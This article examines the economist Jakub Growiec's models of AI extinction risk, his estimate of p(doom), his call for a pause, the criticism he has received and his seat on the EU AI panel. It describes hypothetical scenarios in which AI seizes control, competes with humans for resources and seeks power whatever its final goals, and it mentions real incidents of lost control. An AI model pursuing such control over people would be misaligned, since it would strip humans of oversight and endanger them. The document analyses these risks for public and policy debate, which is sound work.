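With a higher θ, extra consumption loses its value faster and the planner dislikes risk more. The planner discounts later years at a rate of ρ a year, and extinction reduces utility to zero from then on.

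Suppose that a takeover kills everyone at once with probability p and otherwise leads to cornucopia. With θ = 1, the planner is indifferent when

1 − p = (ln c0 + g/ρ)/(ln c0 + gAI/ρ)

Growiec and Prettner set growth without a takeover, g, at 1.75% a year. Their results correspond to a starting consumption, c0, of 47,000, whose natural logarithm is 10.76. If ρ is 3% and growth after a takeover, gAI, is 30%, the right-hand side is (10.76 + 0.58)/(10.76 + 10), or 0.546, so the planner would accept up to a 45% chance of immediate extinction.

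With θ = 2, the answer falls to about 0.001%. Utility is then 1 − 1/C, where C is consumption. It is always below 1, and at a consumption of 47,000 it is already 0.99998. Unlimited wealth could add only 0.00002, so almost no risk of losing everything is worth taking. Logarithmic utility has no such ceiling, and each doubling of consumption adds as much as the one before.

The two economists treated θ = 2 as the realistic case in an earlier version and θ = 1.5 in the April 2026 revision. At θ = 1.5, the planner tolerates a risk of 0.28%, almost 250 times the risk tolerated at θ = 2. If the danger instead keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner at θ = 1.5 never accepts the takeover.

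A lower discount rate can make the planner more or less willing to accept extinction, depending on when it would occur. With θ = 1 and the same growth rates, a planner who discounts at only 0.2% accepts an 88% risk of immediate extinction, against 34% at a rate of 5%, because most of the benefit of faster growth comes later. If extinction is certain but delayed, the planner who discounts at 0.2% requires at least 267 years of rapid growth first, while one who discounts at 3% requires only 42. Logarithmic utility combined with ordinary discounting therefore implies that the planner would knowingly end humanity within the lifetime of today's children in return for four decades of great wealth.

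The very low figures for θ above 1 depend heavily on c0. Growiec and Prettner interpret consumption of 1 as the minimum for subsistence, so a c0 of 47,000 would mean that people now live on 47,000 times that minimum. It looks more like yearly consumption per American in dollars. The unit matters because it determines how much a year of life is worth relative to consumption. American regulators commonly value a life at roughly $10 million, which makes each remaining year worth about six times a year's consumption. The last column resets c0 to match that ratio and leaves ρ and the growth rates unchanged.

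| θ | Value of a year of life when c0 is 47,000, as a multiple of yearly consumption | Tolerable risk when c0 is 47,000 | Tolerable risk when the multiple is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 432 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 46,999 | 0.001% | 8% |

Bounded utility still makes the planner far more cautious, but the conclusion that transformative AI must be almost perfectly safe comes largely from an implausible price on a year of life. One could defend a very high price with the moral argument that humanity's survival matters more than the sum of individual lives, but the choice of unit can't replace that argument.

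### Jones's version of the trade-off

Charles Jones, whose objection to exact growth conditions Growiec had generalized early in his career, had already examined the same choice in "The AI Dilemma" (2024). Growiec and Prettner agree with him that faster growth can justify a large extinction risk only if utility has no upper limit. But Jones assumes that extinction, if it happens, happens when humanity develops the technology, while they allow it to happen decades after a successful start.

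Jones also considered an AI that cures diseases and lowers mortality. This raises the risk worth accepting, because extra years of life add utility even when extra consumption adds almost none. Somebody with 40 years left, who values each year equally apart from a 3% discount rate, would accept a 23% risk of immediate death for the chance to live 80 more years instead, even with no gain in consumption.

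Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that such benefits favor the gamble, but answer that AI could also increase other dangers, for example by designing pathogens, and that the background risk of human extinction is tiny compared with the risk from AI. Background extinction is indeed rare, but the second answer overlooks ordinary deaths, which are common and which cures for disease would reduce. Whether those deaths count depends on whom the planner represents. A planner who represents people alive today has much more to gain from longer lives than one who cares only that humanity continues.

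### What safety would be worth

Growiec and Prettner also asked what share of consumption people in cornucopia would give up every year, forever, to eliminate the risk. The answers below assume θ = 1, the case least favorable to their conclusion, with ρ at 3% and growth at 30%.

| Risk removed | Share of consumption given up each year |
|---|---|
| Certain extinction after 100 years | 92% |
| 10% chance of immediate extinction | 87.5% |
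| The same, plus a 10% chance of extinction after 50 years if humanity survives the takeover | 93.9% |
| 1% chance of each | 25% |

These figures are less sensitive to c0. If a year of life is worth six times yearly consumption, the 87.5% becomes 80%.

These percentages are easy to misread. In an economy growing at 30% a year, people who give up 87.5% of their consumption are only about seven years behind where they would otherwise have been. The two economists convert the 92% into 64% of American GDP, or $17.3 trillion a year, but the American economy is not growing at 30% a year.

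They also argue that people should pay at least 10% of consumption even at the low risk estimated by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, a prominent skeptic. That figure assumes that a takeover has happened, but the probabilities they matched to LeCun include only a 0.5% chance of any takeover and a p(doom) of 0.01%. Under their formula, a 0.01% risk of immediate extinction would justify paying about 0.2% of consumption, or about $40 billion a year in the United States.

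Even that is far above the spending they cite, a dated figure of about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020. Their case that the world spends too little therefore holds even with a much lower estimate of the danger. But they can't show how much to spend, because the calculation assumes that the money removes the risk completely. Jones took up the question of spending in a 2025 paper that cites *The Economics of p(doom)*.

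### Seven rejections and a publication

According to Growiec, editors rejected the paper seven times without sending it to referees. *Futures*, a journal devoted to the study of the future, told him the topic was outside its scope. Another journal sent it out for review and then rejected it.

One referee complained that the probabilities were subjective and lacked empirical support. Growiec replied that nobody can measure the frequency of human extinction from past cases, and that the argument does not need a particular p(doom). He is right about the tolerable risk, which is an output of the calculation. But the claim that humanity is now taking too much risk does require an estimate of p(doom), though a rough one may be enough.

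The same referee asked for practical ways to achieve alignment and corrigibility. Growiec answered that nobody has solved alignment yet. A paper on welfare can reasonably omit the engineering, but the objection raises some doubt about the spending figures, because without a known method nobody can say what the money would buy.

The referees also thought the assumption that a takeover could never be reversed was too absolute. This was their best point, and Growiec answered it with a joke about action heroes. In the paper, he and Prettner do justify the assumption by arguing that AI would keep improving much faster than people. But if people regained control after half of all misaligned takeovers, the first term of p(doom) would fall by half. The risk the planner tolerates would stay the same, so the gamble would look better.

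Growiec blamed the rejections on economists' preference for data and on editors' fear of the subject. The first explanation is plausible, since theory papers about events that have not happened are hard to publish anywhere, but the second is a guess about editors' motives. *Economic Modelling* published the article in 2026, after comments from two reviewers, and Growiec and Prettner released the replication files on 29 May. In the revision, they acknowledge that a single parameter, θ, governs both the planner's dislike of risk and the willingness to trade present for future consumption, so the model cannot separate them.

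### Why a greater threat can weaken the response

Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that the threat of extinction is itself part of the reason people spend so little on preventing it, even though prevention is worth so much. The threat makes people more impatient, so they have less incentive to invest in a future they may not have.

A constant extinction risk of m a year has the same effect on the planner as raising the discount rate from ρ to ρ + m. If each year of survival is worth 1, the whole future is worth 1/(ρ + m). The following figures use this formula with ρ = 3%.

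| Yearly extinction risk | Gain from cutting it by 0.1 percentage points | Gain from cutting it by a tenth | Gain from removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.64 | 0.64 | 8.3 |
| 3% | 0.28 | 0.88 | 16.7 |
| 10% | 0.06 | 0.64 | 25.6 |

The first column of gains shows the paradox. A fixed reduction in risk is worth less when the remaining danger is large, because humanity will probably not survive long enough to benefit. The result is less general than the paper's title suggests. A measure that removes a tenth of the risk becomes more valuable as m rises to ρ, and less valuable as m rises further. Removing the danger altogether is always worth more when the danger is greater, so the paradox is compatible with the high willingness to pay in the p(doom) paper.

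The two economists offer the mechanism as an explanation for weak efforts against climate change, pandemics and the risks of AI. It applies only to people who believe in the danger, so it does not explain the inaction of the many people who have never accepted that AI risk exists.

In 2026 Growiec and Prettner also wrote a paper on taxing AI with Maciej Szkróbka. The subject matters even if humanity survives, because governments that rely on taxing wages will lose much of their revenue if the labor share falls toward zero, as Growiec's growth model implies under full automation.

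## Public warnings, the call for a pause and the EU panel, 2023–2026

Growiec began presenting his argument to the Polish public less than four months after he submitted his first paper on extinction. He dates his first three popular articles to 30 October, 6 November and 13 November 2023 in *Artificial intelligence is a source of existential risk for humanity*, a running list on his website. He wrote them for Homo Digital, a Polish website on digital technology, and asked in their titles when AI would reach the human level, whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) would kill us, and whether an AGI friendly to people was possible. By AGI he means autonomous, general-purpose AI of superhuman intelligence, which is close to what he calls transformative AI in his papers.

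His emphasis then moved from the machines to the people building them. In June 2024 he wrote about the prospect of a Manhattan Project for AI, and in February 2025 about a "suicide race" to AGI. That spring *Gazeta Wyborcza*, Money.pl and Obserwator Finansowy all interviewed him. In February 2026 he wrote about what new documents from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reveal about AI development. A March headline quoted him as warning that AI may kill us "and at least take our jobs". The headline of his interview with Marek Pielach in Obserwator Finansowy on 4 November 2026 returned to alignment: "We're rapidly developing AI, whose goals we don't know". Editors usually write interview headlines, but the titles of Growiec's own articles also moved from open questions to alarm about a race already under way.

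### What he expects to happen

Growiec explained his forecast at length in June 2025, in Obserwator Finansowy's *Świat ery AGI* ("The World of the AGI Era"). He said AI had so far added very little to economic growth because people still had to do many tasks themselves. The turning point would come when AI stopped complementing human thinking and began to replace it. People could then compete with machines only on price, and would soon lose because software, unlike people, can copy itself.

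He suggested that world output might then double every two or three years, which means growth of 41% or 26% a year. Only the slower rate is within the 20–30% he had given as the baseline for his hardware–software model.

His dates for AGI had also moved closer since the 2024 paper, which gave a range of one to four decades. In the June 2025 interview he mentioned 2027, the date in a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, and 2032, the forecast on the prediction site Metaculus. He took both dates from other forecasters, so they are not independent evidence that AGI is near. That August, in a letter applying to join an expert panel of the European Commission, he gave a range of 2 to 10 years.

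The catastrophe Growiec described to Obserwator Finansowy starts with a conflict over resources such as energy, raw materials or water. An AGI would only have to pursue its goals very effectively and need the same resources as people; it would not have to hate them or be conscious. Humanity would lose such a conflict, he said, and either die out or survive as a few people at the AGI's mercy. The AGI would optimize even the size of the population.

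### What an estimate of 85% implies

On his undated homepage, part of a site he was still updating in November 2026, Growiec gives two figures: a p(doom) of 85%, and a p(doom) above 90% if AGI is built. He attaches no time limit to either. If all the risk runs through AGI, the two are connected by

p(doom) = probability of AGI × probability of doom if AGI is built

The probability of AGI is then at least 85%, since the risk from AGI can't exceed 100%, and at most 0.85/0.90, or about 94%. The remaining 15% is the chance that things turn out well, either because nobody builds AGI or because AGI proves harmless. How that 15% divides between the two depends on how far above 90% his second figure lies.

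| Doom if AGI is built | Implied probability of AGI | Nobody builds AGI | AGI arrives without catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 93.4% | 6.6% | 8.4% |
| 95% | 89.5% | 10.5% | 4.5% |
| 99% | 85.9% | 14.1% | 0.9% |

Once the risk from AGI passes about 92%, most of the hope in these numbers lies in not building it.

In the model Growiec and Prettner use to calculate p(doom), AI can cause a catastrophe only by taking over. Growiec's estimate of more than 90% therefore requires both that a takeover is more than 90% likely once AGI exists and that the AGI has less than a 10% chance of staying good for humanity afterwards. Anyone who gives people even a 20% chance of keeping control of AGI cannot share his estimate, however pessimistic they are about alignment.

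Growiec told Obserwator Finansowy that it was a fantasy to think slower, less intelligent people could permanently control a faster and more intelligent AI. He again argued that people would very probably lose control of a superhuman AGI in *Sztuczna inteligencja i wzrost gospodarczy w perspektywie technologicznej osobliwości* (Growiec, 2026), a chapter on AI and growth in a Polish book. This general argument can make loss of control look likely, but it gives much weaker support for a probability as high as 90%. The 85% is his personal judgment, and his economic models take such probabilities as inputs.

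### The case for a pause

On his homepage, Growiec writes that "this is our last chance to pause unsafe AI development" and asks visitors to join PauseAI, a group that campaigns for an international halt to the race toward AGI. In his 2024 paper he had argued only for regulation and slower progress. By June 2025 he was describing the development of the most advanced models as "pure madness" and saying that the most urgent task was to stop the race so that researchers had time to solve alignment.

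Under the formula above, halving the probability of AGI lowers p(doom) as much as halving the danger of AGI once it is built. Growiec wants to attempt both. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, he wrote that researchers should use a pause to test many ideas about alignment without cutting corners to meet a deadline. He admitted that a pause would be hard to achieve, but thought it "at least not entirely impossible", because the obstacles are social and political rather than technological.

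The pause he wants would stop the race to AGI but still allow wide use of existing AI. He told Obserwator Finansowy that Poland could not avoid digital technology and had the skills and infrastructure to build applications of AI. In his view, only American and Chinese organizations were then developing the most advanced models, and the cost of computing power kept everyone else out. He thought Poland should lobby for an end to that race instead of trying to join it. The small number of competitors helps his case, since an agreement between two governments could cover most of the frontier. Both countries would have to pause, because he expects the winner of the race to take most of the market, and a country that paused alone would leave that market to the other.

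The length of the pause is a harder problem. Growiec said in the same interview that nobody knows whether alignment has a solution. If it has none, a pause until researchers find one would never end, much like the ban on AI research he had advised against in 2024.

### Stories of doom and a picture of success

In 2025 Growiec also published three short stories about AI destroying humanity: "The Best of All Possible Worlds", "Agent 002" and "The End-of-the-World Party". One is narrated by an AI system that is calmly satisfied with its own rationality. In another, the developers of a model worry that they are always a few steps behind its preferences.

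He also described a good outcome to Obserwator Finansowy, in which AGI finds cures for cancer and other diseases, people live longer, and nobody has to work. Such a world would need an AGI that cared about people selflessly, and he insisted that researchers must solve alignment before anyone builds AGI. He made the same condition central to the 2026 book chapter.

Alignment would not settle who gets the income, which Growiec called a matter of institutions rather than technology. An AGI might share everything equally, in what the writer Aaron Bastani calls "fully automated luxury communism". But a fairly friendly AGI might favor the citizens of one country, or nearly all the income might go to the shareholders of a few AI companies. He also mentioned a division of humanity into castes, and digital dictatorships run by an AGI. He therefore objects to most utopias partly on economic grounds.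 When wages disappear, people lose their usual claim on what the economy produces, and a rich economy will not automatically replace it.

In January 2026 Growiec wrote an essay about visions of a good future shared with artificial superintelligence. That September he published a story, "Living in 2040: What Success Looks Like", set in a future without superintelligence. This kind of success doesn't depend on solving alignment, and it fits his estimate that AGI would very probably end in disaster.

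By his own model, a pause would also mean forgoing a lasting acceleration in growth, which requires machines to do every essential task. Growiec does not want growth to end. He told Obserwator Finansowy that living standards cannot keep rising without it, and that people would hardly give it up willingly, since the drive for progress is innate. If he is right about that, people who could build AGI but chose not to would be under constant pressure to reconsider, and a pause would last only if fear of catastrophe were stronger than this drive.

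### Is AI only a tool?

The American writer James Pethokoukis, who publishes the pro-growth newsletter *Faster, Please!*, took *The Economics of p(doom)* as evidence that some people who talk about caution really want to end AI development. In *The economics of AI apocalypse*, Pethokoukis (2025) argued that the paper's conclusions rest on unprovable assumptions about risk and the future, and that slightly different assumptions would lead to different advice. He is right that the conclusions are sensitive to the assumptions, since the tolerable risk of extinction depends heavily on how much the paper's planner dislikes risk.

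Pethokoukis also thought the paper was too dismissive of dangers that advanced AI might help reduce, including pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Growiec and Prettner replied that the background risk of extinction is tiny, but in doing so they gave little weight to disasters that would kill millions without causing extinction.

The investor Marc Andreessen raised a deeper objection to Growiec's view in 2023, when he wrote that AI is code that people build and control, and that it has no goals because it is not alive. Growiec's argument does not require AI to be alive or have feelings. A chess program can beat people without wanting to win in the human sense. But Andreessen also wrote that AI, unlike animals, had not evolved to fight for survival, which weakens Growiec's comparison between AI and human evolution.

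Pethokoukis was more open to spending on safety than to stopping AI. He cited an estimate by Charles Jones that governments should spend at least 1% of output on reducing AI's existential risk, with an average of 8% across many scenarios. He concluded that a large federal program of safety research "might be warranted". In practice, he and Growiec therefore disagree mainly about the pause. Pethokoukis expected AI to keep advancing faster than regulation and preferred to adapt along the way.

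Many economists believe that AI will remain a tool. Growiec, who calls himself a "self-proclaimed doomer" on LessWrong, wrote there that his colleagues typically assume this without saying so. In the June 2025 interview he called them the "conservative" camp and named Daron Acemoglu as a member. They base their forecasts on technologies and effects already visible in historical data, whereas the "radical" camp, which he feels closer to, extrapolates the rapid growth of AI's abilities. Others can check the inputs to the conservative forecasts, but data from a period when people were still necessary can't show what happens once they no longer are.

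Growiec replied to the assumption with an argument about competition. If a firm automates every level of its operations except its chief executive, he reasoned, the executive becomes a bottleneck and may slow the firm down by orders of magnitude. A rival that automates this job too can then drive the firm out of the market. He concluded that automating "all tasks" amounts to an AI takeover, because those tasks include management and politics.

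The argument explains well why firms might give up control without wanting to. It applies less well where a law requires every competitor to keep a person in charge, because rivals then can't gain an advantage by giving up control. But other countries might not adopt such a law, which is also the difficulty with a pause.

He used the same reasoning to explain why AI researchers, when surveyed, expect the full automation of labor much later than machines that can do every task. He accepted that costs and legal limits could cause some delay, but suspected that some respondents were avoiding the thought of a takeover. This is a guess about their motives, and they may simply expect institutions to change slowly.

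### Would a superintelligence share human values?

Some LessWrong readers accept that AI may become an independent agent but doubt that it would be dangerous. They think human values are a "natural abstraction", a pattern that intelligent systems tend to discover, so aligning AI with them would be easier than pessimists believe.

Growiec answered that this was probably true but didn't help. Humans are animals that seek power and put themselves above other creatures, he wrote, so an AI with human values might treat people the same way. People want a superintelligence to care for humanity selflessly and permanently, and he thought that really was "a fragile, tiny target". He therefore thought the readers could be right about values and the thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, could still be right about the outcome.

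The reply shows that the hopeful view is ambiguous, but it also considers only some human values. People also care for children, strangers and sometimes animals. An AI that learned from human behavior might acquire this care along with the ambition, and Growiec gives no clear reason why only the ambition would survive. He relies here on local control maximization, his claim that capable agents seek control whatever their final goals. He also rejects the idea that sufficiently intelligent minds would discover an objective morality and obey it.

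When the discussion turned to moral progress, Growiec agreed that human rights, democracy and the welfare state had expanded, but pointed out that demand for skilled human labor had been rising at the same time. He feared that these trends could reverse if full automation made human work worthless. On animal rights, he mentioned factory farming. The correlation doesn't prove that people gained rights because employers needed them, and the explanation fits some protections badly, such as those for people too ill to work. The worry is still serious, because it would apply even if AI remained obedient to a small group of owners.

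### Appointment to the EU panel

On 16 June 2025 the European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) invited applications for a panel of 60 independent experts to help enforce the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. Growiec applied in August. The Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the panel, which included him, on 1 June 2026.

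The panel deals mainly with general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and include the models behind chatbots. It advises the Commission's AI Office and national authorities on how to evaluate and classify these models, and helps them with cross-border market surveillance. It can also alert the AI Office to systemic risks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Enforcement stays with the authorities, so Growiec's membership does not let him impose the pause he campaigns for.

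According to the European Commission, panel members serve renewable 24-month terms in a personal capacity and sign declarations of confidentiality. The Commission allowed at most three nationals of any country, and Growiec, Sebastian Cygert and Katarzyna Wac are the three from Poland. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and Yoshua Bengio is also a member. The panel's rules, published on EUR-Lex, require its experts to be independent of AI providers and provide for payment when they carry out tasks for the AI Office.

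Nor does Growiec speak for Poland's central bank, as a notice at the end of the June 2025 interview in Obserwator Finansowy makes clear.

The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which people had lost control of AI models. It also discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, and whether people can still monitor what models are doing. These subjects are close to Growiec's warnings, but the Commission's notice of the meeting lists only the topics, not the views of Growiec or any other member.
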